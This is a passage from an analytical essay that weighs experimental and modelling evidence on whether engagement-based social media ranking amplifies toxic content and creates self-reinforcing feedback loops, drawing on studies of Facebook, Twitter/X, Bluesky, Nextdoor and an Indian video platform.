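Most of the effect came from the racist post, which raised clicks by 9.4 points. However, that comparison changes the subject as well as the toxicity, and many people with no interest in a complaint about Mondays would wonder how others had responded to open racism. The expletive pair is a better test of rudeness because it changes the tone but keeps roughly the same message. In that pair, clicks rose by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval about −1 to +7) overall and by 6.9 points among people who had passed all the comprehension checks. Each comparison rests on one pair of posts, so neither figure is strong evidence about hateful or rude posts in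 general.

Topic could also have distorted the field experiment's results if hiding toxic posts mostly meant hiding political ones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had a language model sort what people saw into 26 subjects. Only the shares of personal finance and of films and television changed significantly, and chance would produce one or two such results out of 26. But the categories are so broad that a report on a budget vote and a quarrel about abortion can both count as politics, so the extension may have hidden the more divisive subjects within a category.

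### What users then wrote

The extension never hid a user's own posts, yet those also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The researchers call this contagion, but it could equally be that people saw fewer insults to respond to. Either way, the drop is direct evidence for part of premise 3, that what people see changes what they produce.

The strength of any feedback loop depends partly on how much users' writing changes with what they see. On Twitter, the average toxicity score of what users saw fell by 0.048 and that of what they wrote fell by 0.019, or 0.4 points for each point of reduced exposure. On Facebook the ratio was about 0.55. These ratios are probably too low, because the extension didn't work on phones. Participants said they did about 60% of their Twitter browsing and 56% of their Facebook browsing on a desktop. If they saw as much toxic content on their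 phones as before, the ratios would be roughly 0.65 and 1. The Facebook estimate is also very imprecise, so these data can't show whether toxicity fades or persists as it passes from what users read to what they write.

### Engagement against people's own wishes

Economists usually assume that people's choices reveal their preferences, so users who spend less time on a cleaner feed might be missing something they enjoyed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop this assumption. The people in their model hold considered preferences about how to spend their time, but can also act on impulse while scrolling.

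A simplified version with invented numbers shows what follows. A user decides on reflection whether to open the app. Once she is in, each item has a probability p of tempting her to take another. An item is worth v to her on reflection, and the time it takes is worth w. Then

expected items per visit = 1 / (1 − p)

expected benefit per visit = (v − w) / (1 − p)

When w = 1, p = 0.90 and v = 1.2, she sees 10 items and gains 2. If the platform moves to more provocative content, so that p rises to 0.95 and v falls to 1.05, she sees 20 items and gains 1. The change doubles her engagement but halves her benefit. If v then falls to 0.95, she loses 1 on every visit, and she stops opening the app once she realises this. Kleinberg and his co-authors describe the same pattern, in which changes steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. A platform that looked only at engagement would have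 considered every change before that point an improvement.

Toxic content can increase engagement even when users aren't acting on impulse. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) show that harmful content can be profitable if it makes further time on the platform more worthwhile. For example, a shop owner would rather nobody called her a fraud, but once somebody has, she has reason to stay and answer. A platform funded by advertising profits from the extra time. Setting aside the effects that users have on one another, a platform funded by subscriptions doesn't, because the unpleasantness lowers what she is willing to pay.

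The survey experiment tested this by asking participants how much money they would want to copy out 100 similar posts. Those who saw the racist post asked for $0.62 more than those who saw its control, on an average of about $13.60, and rated the practice posts much less entertaining (24 out of 100 against 35). The expletive changed the amount requested by three cents and made the posts slightly more entertaining. So people clicked more under the racist post without wanting more posts like it.

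Evidence that toxicity makes people worse off is weaker. The $0.62 difference is not significant without the pilot study's participants. About half of the users answered a survey at the end of the field experiment, which found no significant effect on well-being. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised their abstract in May 2026, they kept the finding on curiosity but removed the mention of welfare.

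### Studies that found no cost

The largest experiments found that hiding toxic content had no significant effect on engagement. Grüning and Katsaros report two trials, each with 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a network where neighbours talk under their real names. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after users reported them, which cut views of such comments by 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, it scored posts and comments with the Perspective classifier as soon as they appeared and hid those scoring 0.70 or above. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Over the next 60 days, there was no significant change in how often people visited, how much they read or how much they wrote, and they didn't write fewer offensive posts.

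Nextdoor had very little toxicity to remove, which may explain why this result appears to contradict the browser experiment. Users in the second trial's control group saw about one offensive post in every 1,750. Including comments, the filter removed roughly one item in 1,000, whereas the browser extension removed 66 in 1,000. If each hidden item had reduced time on Nextdoor as much as it seems to have on Facebook, total time would have fallen by about 0.2%. But the trial was designed to detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations, which for visits is roughly 7% of the average because some people use Nextdoor much more than others.

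Grüning and Katsaros also ran a Bayesian analysis, which favours "no effect" on nearly every outcome. But it used random subsamples of only 1,000 users, and it favours "no effect" even on views of offensive comments, which the filter had cut by about 70%, so it can't rule out small effects. The trials show that a platform with little toxic content can hide it without noticeably reducing engagement, but they provide almost no evidence about a platform where toxic content makes up 5% of the feed.

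A separate experiment on X is consistent with the browser study. According to the technology news site The Decoder, researchers used a language model to find hostile political posts, and participants whose feeds no longer contained them spent less time on the platform and engaged slightly less.

By contrast, Chhabra, De and Duskin (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report that feeds can reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement. They assigned people on Facebook, X and Reddit to one of five alternative rankers or a control, and 9,386 kept the study's extension for at least a week. Polarisation is different from toxicity, however, and these rankers could add posts as well as remove them. The two results are compatible if good replacements can hold people's attention as well as the posts they displace, because a toxic post's engagement premium always depends on what would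 have been shown instead.

The effect of toxicity on engagement also varies between people. In the browser experiment, engagement fell more among users whose feeds had initially been more toxic than the median. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a trial on an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, which replaced some users' personalised feeds with random posts. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but the number that users shared fell by only 20%, so they shared a larger proportion of those they saw. A random feed changes far more than toxicity, so the trial can't isolate how much extra engagement toxicity draws, but it suggests that some users remain interested in toxic posts after the algorithm stops choosing posts for them.

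Six weeks may also be too short to see people leave or return. The drop in engagement was stable from week to week, with no sign of a reversal. But another experiment with the same kind of extension, reported in Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), *Essays on Economics of Media*, replaced people's personalised Facebook advertisements with generic ones. It found no significant change in time spent after six weeks but a 13% fall over about 19 weeks, though this result doesn't hold under more cautious error estimates. If people are as slow to notice that a feed has become more pleasant, the drop in engagement from hiding toxic posts could shrink after a few months. Nextdoor followed some users for 200 days and still saw no change, but its feed had hardly changed.

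### How large the premium is

The best estimate is that toxicity makes people about a fifth more likely to open a post's comments, with a smaller increase if the post is merely rude. In the browser experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the change in total time was a loss of 4% to 15% on Facebook, and ran from a loss of 10% to a gain of 7% on Twitter. Toxic posts don't reliably get more likes, and the effect on replies hasn't been measured.

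Premise 1 therefore holds for clicks, and on Facebook for time spent, but the effect is modest. All the effects in these experiments are far smaller than the one in the earlier ranking example, where the invented hostile post was eight times as likely as the others to get a reply. A 20% advantage would change the order of two posts only if their scores were already similar. However, these averages are less relevant when a ranker makes a separate prediction for every viewer, because it can show hostile posts to the minority who find them hard to resist.

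## Whether engagement ranking shows people more harmful content

Even a modest engagement premium can greatly affect how many toxic posts end up in a feed. If forty posts with nearly equal scores compete for ten places, a toxic post that attracts a fifth more clicks than its rivals will usually get a place. The size of the premium therefore isn't enough to establish premise 2, that ranking by engagement shows people more harmful content than another ranking would. That premise needs its own evidence, and whether it holds depends on which other ranking is used for comparison.

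### More than what?

Amplification, the gap between two feeds introduced earlier, is easiest to compare as a ratio:

amplification = harmful share under the ranking / harmful share under the comparison

Above 1, the ranking shows more harmful content than the comparison does, and below 1 it shows less.

Suppose that 6% of the posts in one viewer's engagement-ranked feed are toxic. She follows polite people on a rude platform, and four other rankings would have given her these feeds:

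| Comparison | What she would see | Toxic share | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Posts she says she wants to see | 2% | 3 |
| Chronological | The newest posts from accounts she follows | 3% | 2 |
| Random | Posts drawn by lot from the whole platform | 8% | 0.75 |
| Non-personalised | The platform's most popular posts, the same for everyone | 10% | 0.6 |

A critic could truthfully report that the platform's ranking triples her exposure to toxicity, while the platform's press office could truthfully report a 40% reduction.

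Comparing a viewer's feed with a chronological one shows what the ranker adds to her own choice of accounts. A random feed shows what happens when everyone gets the same mix of posts. Popular posts also reflect engagement, so comparing her feed with them isolates the effect of personalisation. Comparing it with her stated preferences shows whether the ranker departs from what she would choose on reflection.

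None of these ratios measures growth. If creators learn that insults attract attention, and the toxic share doubles from 6% to 12% in her feed and from 3% to 6% in the chronological one, amplification is still 2 although she sees twice as much toxicity. Amplification can also rise while harm falls. If the shares drop to 4% and 1%, for example, it rises to 4.

### Newest posts first

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten the ranking would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

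The engagement timeline was angrier than the chronological one by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary) and contained more hostility between political camps by 0.24. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement timeline would be angrier than one from the chronological timeline roughly 63% of the time, and more hostile roughly 57% of the time. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations, which corresponds to roughly 70%. The language model GPT-4 gave similar results when it answered the same questions, which is some evidence that the gaps didn't arise from readers misjudging tweets from the other political side.

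Neither measure is toxicity in the strict sense, because a furious tweet can be perfectly polite.

Milli and colleagues point out that the chronological timeline is also an imperfect baseline. Creators adapt to the ranker, and people tend to follow accounts it has already shown them. Both effects make the chronological timeline resemble the engagement one, so the gap between them may understate the ranker's long-run influence. An audit at one point in time can't detect this.

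Field experiments can follow people for longer. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes one on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feed algorithms. William Brady and his colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed them in chronological order, and one, which the researchers designed, reduced the influence of extreme users.

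Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a baseline of nearly a quarter of posts being political and about 6% being toxic. From a baseline of a quarter, a 37% increase would make about a third of the feed political, and an 80% increase would make it 45%. Outrage and political content increased the most, but the engagement feed also amplified toxic political content.

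Amplification rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, a kind of change over time that few studies of ranking measure. The rise need not have come from a feedback loop, however. The election fell between the two measurements, and people may have reacted more strongly to angry posts once they knew the result, which would immediately raise those posts' predicted engagement. Participants on the engagement feed didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared compared with the other groups, so any loop through readers' own behaviour was weak over those eight weeks. The experiment couldn't test whether creators would adapt, because 2,000 readers are too small an audience to change what people write.

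People seem to take cues from engagement-ranked feeds about what is normal. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform, where engagement ranking over-represented moral and emotional political posts. Participants then overestimated how common it was to post such things, and this was linked to stronger intentions to post them. Intending to post on a simulated platform is much easier than posting where your friends can see it, which may be why the Bluesky experiment found no significant change in behaviour.

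An older experiment found mixed effects. In 2020, Meta let outside researchers switch consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the American election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that Facebook users on the chronological feed saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. Compared with that feed, Facebook's ranking therefore amplified incivility and reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources for the same people. A ranker can reduce this exposure by demoting sources the platform distrusts, which a purely chronological feed can't do. A single figure for "harmful content" could therefore hide two large effects that cancel out.

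The Meta experiment found no significant effect on how people felt about the opposing party. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. These political results are weak evidence about toxicity, but the difference between them is a reason not to generalise from one company's ranker to another's.

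### A random draw

A chronological feed still depends on whom people follow. The Indian trial mentioned earlier removed that influence too, because the economist Aarushi Kalra gave some users random posts. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, her paper on the trial, calls the platform TipTop to conceal its name. The main analysis covers 231,814 active users who had chosen Hindi as their language. From February 2023, 63,041 of them saw posts drawn at random from the two million that appear in Hindi each day. The rest kept the usual ranking, which is designed to maximise time on the platform. Kalra counted a post as toxic if Google's Perspective classifier scored it above 0.2.

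Users viewed 27% fewer toxic posts on average, but the number rose for some users and fell for others. The table shows how many toxic posts users viewed in the first month, with users grouped by how toxic their feeds were before the experiment. The ratios here compare numbers of posts rather than proportions.

| Users | Personalised feed | Random feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 14 | 1.4 |
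| Fifth with the most toxic feeds beforehand | 38 | 19 | 2.0 |
| Fifth with the least toxic feeds beforehand | 10 | 13 | 0.8 |

The same ranker doubled the number of toxic posts that one group saw and cut the number for another by about a quarter. It seems to have shown more toxic posts to people who had engaged with them before and fewer to many of those who hadn't. Most users of a personalised platform could therefore have an acceptable feed while a minority get one that is much worse than average.

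The number of toxic posts people view also depends on how many posts they view in total, and an engaging ranking keeps them looking for longer. Users with random feeds spent 35% less time on TipTop and viewed 14% fewer posts. The average toxic share of what they viewed fell by only 0.64 percentage points, or 8.7% according to the November 2024 draft of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*. Amplification was therefore about 1.1 when measured by share, rather than 1.4 by count. Kalra (2026), in *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, attributes the 27% fall in toxic posts viewed mainly to people with more interest in toxic content using the platform less.

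The right measure depends on the complaint. If each post attacking Muslims does damage, the number of views matters, and a ranking that keeps people scrolling is partly responsible for the extra views. If the complaint is that engagement ranking makes the mix of posts nastier, the share of harmful posts matters, and on TipTop the difference in that share was small.

Some users seem to have looked for content that the random feed no longer showed them. Those whose feeds had been the most toxic reported spending more time on other platforms, so their total exposure to toxic posts may have fallen by less than their exposure on TipTop. Users given the random feed also searched more, although posts found by searching made up only 0.01% of all views.

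Treated users also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, an increase of 18%. Kalra interprets this as people seeking out content that suits their tastes, but it could also happen without any seeking. TipTop's users mostly share posts on WhatsApp. A man who forwards one political post to his family group every evening may see five such posts one day and three the next, and his rate of sharing rises on the day he sees fewer.

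There is clearer evidence that seeing toxic posts didn't make users want more of them among the people whose feeds had been mildest. They saw about 30% more toxic posts than before, or than they would have without the random feed, but didn't share more of them. Surveys after the experiment also found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and were precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points. Nearly eleven months of random feeds may be too short to change people's tastes, but a feedback loop that depends on such a change would then have to work slowly.

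### What people say they want

All this is compatible with the defence that engagement ranking gives people what they want. On this view, if some users like toxic posts, a ranker that shows those users more of them is only responding to demand.

Kalra's economic model can't show whether that is true. In the model, the ranker maximises the number of posts a user views by matching the toxic share of her feed to her taste for toxic content. Kalra therefore infers each user's taste from the share of toxic posts the ranker showed her before the experiment. This is a reasonable way to estimate the model, but it assumes that the earlier feed matched her taste, which is the point in dispute.

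Milli and colleagues asked participants directly, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, participants rated the engagement timeline 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological one, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. So the defence that engagement ranking shows people what they want narrowly holds for Twitter's ranking as a whole, but not for political tweets.

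The researchers then built a third timeline for each participant from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the participant most wanted to see. It was less angry than the engagement timeline and contained less hostility between political camps, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side, which readers appear content to see, remained about as common. Compared with this timeline, engagement ranking therefore mainly amplifies posts that insult the reader's own side.

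Stated preferences are also imperfect evidence, because people may give answers that make them look good. The third timeline was drawn from a pool of only about twenty tweets, around half of which the engagement ranker had selected. With a larger pool, participants might have found polite tweets from the other side that they were happy to read.

The study of X feeds mentioned earlier, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), asked its 715 participants how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then measured which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. They used only posts from accounts the participant followed, to avoid confusing the effect of ranking with the effect of adding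 strangers' posts.

Agreement was measured with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The average correlation was 0.30 between participants' own values and the posts of the accounts they followed, but −0.15 between their own values and what the ranker promoted. People had chosen accounts that broadly suited them, and the ranker tended to favour the less suitable posts. The correlation with what the ranker promoted was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found the same gap between the parties, but with a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

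A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and the values a post expresses don't measure how harmful it is. The ranker favoured posts expressing tradition and the security of society, and disfavoured those expressing caring, but a post about security might be a lurid crime video or a flood warning. Engadget's headline, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, therefore overstates the findings.

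Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Among both Republicans and Democrats, reposts and likes agreed fairly well with users' values (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41). For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. If Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the ranker treats replies as a sign of interest, it will show them more such posts, giving them more to reply to.

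This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers recorded 961 acts of engagement with labelled posts, by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65 replies, split between two parties. The researchers also measured each participant's feed only once and followed their engagement for 24 hours, so they couldn't observe whether that engagement changed what the participant saw later. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that a larger causal study still has to test the mechanism.

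X responded to the study by saying that in 2026 it changed how it weights predicted replies. Feeds from 2024 can't confirm or refute that claim. The formula has certainly changed since 2023, when a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, according to Epstein and colleagues. With the weights that X released in August 2026, a predicted reply counts 10 times as much as a predicted like for most posts, and 40 times as much between users who follow each other.

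If most angry replies are to strangers, this change should reduce the number of posts that provoke them. The size of the reduction depends on how often the model predicts such replies and on how competing posts score, neither of which can be determined from the weights. A boost for friends may also promote quarrels between them.

### A few prolific posters

Brady offers another explanation for the toxicity people encounter, which is that a small number of extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. The Bluesky participants could encounter these users whichever feed they had, and random assignment made the groups similar, on average, in their tastes and in the accounts they followed. So neither the extreme users nor the participants' tastes can explain the difference between the feeds unless the ranker treated the posts differently.

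This evidence supports premise 2 fairly well for angry and hostile political posts, at least compared with a chronological feed. The evidence is weaker for toxicity in the strict sense. The TipTop experiment suggests that the toxic share of a feed is amplified by a factor of only about 1.1 on average, with much larger effects for the minority whose feeds were already toxic.

Prolific posters do affect the comparison and can make an engagement ranking look better than it is. A chronological feed gives each account space in proportion to how often it posts. Suppose a viewer follows 100 accounts, two of which post 49 times a day while the rest post once. Those two write half of the 196 posts in her chronological feed. If 20% of their posts are toxic, compared with 1% of everyone else's, the feed is 10.5% toxic. A feed with one post from each account would be only 1.4% toxic.

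If 6% of the posts an engagement ranking showed her were toxic, its amplification would be 0.57 against the chronological feed and 4.3 against the feed with one post per account. Accounts that post often fill more of a chronological feed, which may also help explain why Meta's chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content, if untrustworthy sources post more often than people's friends do.

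Brady's third feed was meant to deal with prolific posters directly. It consistently showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed did, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. This is good evidence that a platform can reduce toxicity without making its users unhappy, and it fits the finding that Twitter users didn't want the political tweets the site's ranking chose for them.

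The results from this feed are weaker evidence about the effect of prolific posters, because the feed changed three things at once. It ranked very frequent posters lower, made toxic posts less likely to appear whoever wrote them, and made constructive posts more likely to appear. Demoting toxic posts would leave fewer of them in the feed even if every user posted equally often. To measure the effect of prolific posters, an experimenter would have to limit the number of posts from each account and leave the rest of the ranking unchanged.

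## When a feedback loop makes harm grow and when it levels off

Premises 3 and 4 are that each round leaves more harm for the next one to start from, and that nothing stops the rise. Few studies have followed a platform for long enough to check this, so much of the argument relies on mathematical models. Researchers can use these models to work out what would have to be true for harm to keep growing, but not to establish what happens on a real platform.

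### A minimal model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A platform begins each round with a pool of posts, of which a share h is harmful. Harmful posts get r times as much engagement as other posts, so their share of all engagement is

r h / (1 + (r − 1) h)

Creators copy whatever did well, so in most of the next pool the harmful share equals the harmful share of the last round's engagement. The remaining fraction, a, consists of fresh posts by people who pay no attention to engagement, and 2% of those are harmful. Therefore

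h(next) = (1 − a) × r h / (1 + (r − 1) h) + 0.02 a

Let r be 1.2, roughly the advantage toxic posts had in the survey experiment on opening comments. The result then depends heavily on how much of the pool is fresh.

| Round | Harmful share if half the pool is fresh (a = 0.5) | Harmful share if a tenth is fresh (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 6.8% |
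| 30 | 2.5% | 24% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 38% |
| Eventually | 2.5% | 43% |

After one round the two platforms look almost the same. To see why they part, suppose that harmful posts are still rare and that their share goes up by an extra 0.1 percentage points. The denominator in the formula is then close to 1, so the extra harm in the next round is about (1 − a) r times 0.1 points. This factor is the loop gain:

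loop gain = (1 − a) r

When half the pool is fresh, the loop gain is 0.6, and the extra 0.1 points shrink to 0.06, then 0.036, and on toward zero. When only a tenth is fresh, the gain is 1.08, and they grow to 0.108, then 0.117. A small rise in harm therefore keeps growing only if the loop gain, (1 − a) r, is above 1. With r at 1.2, that happens when less than about 17% of the pool is fresh.

With a loop gain below 1, the first platform still ends up with 2.5% harmful posts instead of 2%, but the share doesn't keep growing. A gain above 1 doesn't produce endless growth either, because harmful posts compete more with one another for engagement as they become common. On the platform where the gain starts above 1, it has fallen to 0.92 by the time harmful posts make up 43% of the pool. Read literally, premise 4 is therefore false even there, although harmful posts still become a large share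 of the pool. They take over the whole pool only if no new posts ever arrive, in which case they are the majority after 22 rounds.

When the gain is close to 1, small changes can greatly alter the harmful share of the pool. If moderators on the second platform remove one harmful post in ten before anyone sees it, the gain drops to 0.97 and the harmful share settles near 6% instead of 43%. If r is 1.1 instead of 1.2, the share settles near 10%. No experiment has measured r precisely enough to tell these outcomes apart, and nobody seems to have measured the value of a.

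The browser experiment that hid toxic posts allows a very rough estimate of the gain in one real loop, where what ordinary users see affects what they write. Multiplying the experiment's estimates of that effect by a ranking premium of 1.2 gives a gain of 0.5 to 0.8 for Twitter and 0.7 to 1.2 for Facebook. The Facebook range includes 1, and the estimate behind it is very imprecise. Neither range covers people who deliberately write hostile posts to get attention.

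### Interest that feeds on itself

Most published models follow one user at a time. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, 2019) assume that a user's interest in an item changes whenever the system shows it to her. They call her interest degenerate if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began.

In their simplest version, the system keeps showing her the same item, and

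next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

Here 1 + k acts as the loop gain. If it is between −1 and 1, her interest settles at −b/k, much as the attention span settled in the earlier toy model, where the factor was 0.5. If the gain is above 1, her interest moves away from that point exponentially. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten rounds and to 117 after fifty.

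However, an interest of −1, meaning mild dislike, falls to −117 over the same fifty rounds. The loop therefore makes some users keener on insults and others more averse to them, and an average over all users could hide both changes. It also means that interests can grow in size, whether positive or negative, without harm growing.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that when interest changes partly by chance, it degenerates under what they call "very mild conditions". Their weaker theorem requires only that interest above some level always has some chance of rising, and that interest below it always has some chance of falling. This condition is too mild to support premise 3. Suppose a user's interest goes up or down by one step each day, depending on a fair coin toss. Her interest meets the condition and degenerates, because a random walk eventually wanders arbitrarily far from its starting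 point. But nothing reinforces her interest, and it keeps returning to where it started.

Jiang and colleagues' stronger theorem, in which interest becomes extreme and stays that way, also requires an average outward push that doesn't fade as interest becomes extreme. Premise 3 depends on something like this push. They have no data on whether people experience it, and they acknowledge that nobody can observe interest directly.

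A simulation then shows a user five items at a time from a pool of 100. Clicking an item raises her interest in it by a step whose size depends on the item, and ignoring it lowers her interest by the same step. Her interests changed fastest when the system was given the items with the largest steps, and next fastest when it was given her current interests. They changed more slowly under two learning algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, which sometimes recommend items whose appeal is uncertain. Under all four methods, both her interests and what she saw soon narrowed to about five items. Her interests changed most slowly under random recommendations, but they still drifted, because in this model the user's own reactions drive the loop. The ranker affects how fast it runs.

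About half of the items have a negative step, so a click lowers her interest, as when somebody tires of a joke. The more she likes such an item, the more she clicks on it and the faster she tires of it, which pulls her interest back towards zero. Jiang and colleagues therefore can't be right that interest in every item goes to infinity. They built this boredom effect into their simulation but don't discuss it.

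They do discuss two ways to slow the feedback loop. One is exploration, where the system shows some items it doesn't expect to do best, and the other is a growing supply of new items. A small amount of exploration can backfire. When they added a little random noise to the system that knew the user's current interests, those interests changed faster, because the system happened to show items that shifted them more. Larger amounts of noise slowed the change.

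Adding new items helps because the system can then limit how often it shows any one item. Jiang and colleagues show that guaranteeing such a limit requires the pool of items to grow at least in proportion to time. Growth at that rate stopped the drift under Thompson sampling, and slower growth was enough for UCB and for random recommendations. Adding items didn't help with the two systems that knew the user's interests or the step sizes, because they kept choosing the same kind of item.

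A social network's constant supply of new posts doesn't necessarily meet this condition, because an "item" in the model can also be a category. If a user's taste for insults is growing, a thousand new insults a day won't interrupt it. The fresh posts in the minimal model hold back the growth of harm because only 2% of them are harmful, and novelty alone wouldn't have the same effect.

### A ranker that never catches up

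In the model of Jiang and colleagues, the system cannot use a user's reaction to one insult to predict her reaction to the next. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that real recommenders generalise from one item to similar ones. Their model describes each item by a fixed list of features and each user by a list of estimated tastes for those features. The system multiplies each feature's value by the user's estimated taste for it and adds up the results to get a score, which it converts into a predicted probability that she will like the item. A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of 0.5 means 62%. The system shows high-scoring items more often, observes her reactions and corrects its estimates of her tastes.

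The result then depends on Kalimeris and colleagues' assumption that a user is always slightly more extreme than the system predicts. She likes items with positive scores a little more often than predicted, and items with negative scores a little less often. For a user who isn't very sensitive to recommendations, the system might predict a 62% chance that she likes an item when the true probability is 66%. The system raises its estimate, but by then her true probability has risen too.

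Kalimeris and colleagues prove that such a system has only one resting point, where the user has no preferences, and that any slight preference leads away from it. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the system's predictions are never exactly right. In the earlier example, the viewer replied to exactly as many hostile posts as the model predicted, and the loop stood still.

They also prove that the user's estimated tastes become stronger in every round, but the increases can shrink towards zero. In their formula, tastes drift less as opinions become firmer, on the grounds that someone who already loves a type of video has little room to love it more. If a user of low sensitivity sees a single type of content and the system corrects its estimate at full speed, her score rises by 0.034 in a round when it is 0.5 and by 0.001 when it is 2. When it is 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance of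 liking the item, it rises by 0.000004, which is too little to measure.

The harm in this model falls on people who already have some taste for harmful content. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), the same team's plain-language account of the work, explains that these users get more and more of it even if it is rare on the platform. Users who start out disliking it get less. This is compatible with the trial of random feeds in India, although that trial didn't show tastes changing.

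The team ran one experiment on people, using a large video recommender at Facebook. They demoted videos with borderline nudity for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. These users saw fewer such videos, and engagement rose by about 2%.

This is good evidence that a platform can demote at least this kind of content without losing much engagement. But it doesn't test the assumption about drift and, if anything, counts slightly against it. If these users had liked the videos even more than the ranker predicted, demoting the videos should have reduced engagement. The increase fits better with a ranker that had overestimated their interest, perhaps because people click on nudity and then don't enjoy it or don't come back.

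### When a penalty for harm changes nothing

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* that penalising harm in the ranker's objective can completely fail to stop the loop if the ranker treats people's tastes as fixed.

In their model, the platform never recommends anything harmful. A user either picks one of the recommended items or goes looking for something on her own, and only then might she choose a harmful item. Her chance of choosing any item is proportional to a score that depends on how well the item matches her tastes. Call the probability that she clicks on a recommendation p, and the probability that she picks something harmful when she looks for herself q. The ranker maximises clicks minus a penalty for harm, with a weight λ:

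objective = p − λ (1 − p) q = p (1 + λq) − λq

If her tastes are fixed, q is a constant, and the objective is highest when p is highest. The ranker therefore makes the same recommendations whether λ is zero or very large. The platform's engineers could truthfully say that their system penalises harm, even though the penalty has no effect on its recommendations.

That changes if recommendations affect tastes. Chee and colleagues assume that each choice moves a user's tastes a little towards the chosen item, while a fixed inherent profile pulls them back, so q depends on what the platform recommends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a violent but permissible film gets clicks 80% of the time and a comedy 70%. If q is 0.2 in both cases, the violent film leads to harm 4% of the time and the comedy 6%, so the violent film gets more clicks and leads to less harm. But if repeatedly recommending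 violent films gradually raises q to 0.4, the violent film leads to harm 8% of the time. The comedy is then the better recommendation if λ is above 5.

Regularly updating the ranker as tastes change isn't enough. Chee and colleagues examine a procedure that finds the best recommendations for a user's current tastes, works out what those tastes would become in the long run under those recommendations, and repeats. Each time it chooses recommendations, it treats tastes as fixed, so the penalty again has no effect on the choice. They prove that the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best available policy.

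The pull of the inherent profile helps tastes settle. If the items' influence is small enough, the loop gain is below 1, meaning that any two starting points get closer together at every step of the calculation. Tastes then settle somewhere between the inherent profile and the average item the user consumes. The simulated tastes settled in every experiment for which Chee and colleagues report convergence.

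They estimated the tastes of 100 users from real film ratings, and counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. They compared a policy that plans for its long-run effect on tastes with one that maximises clicks for the users' original tastes, and with random recommendations. Of the genres they single out, the table gives the long-run probabilities for those with the largest and smallest improvements over random recommendations.

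| Policy | Sci-fi: clicks | Sci-fi: harm | Adventure: clicks | Adventure: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for changing tastes | 81% | 3.7% | 68% | 4.1% |
| Maximises clicks for original tastes | 75% | 5.4% | 65% | 4.8% |
| Random | 39% | 12.9% | 30% | 9.5% |

Chee and colleagues report that their policy scores up to 77% higher on the combined objective than random recommendations. The 77% figure is for science fiction, where the same calculation gives a 37% gain over the policy that maximises clicks for users' original tastes, and harm falls from 5.4% to 3.7%.

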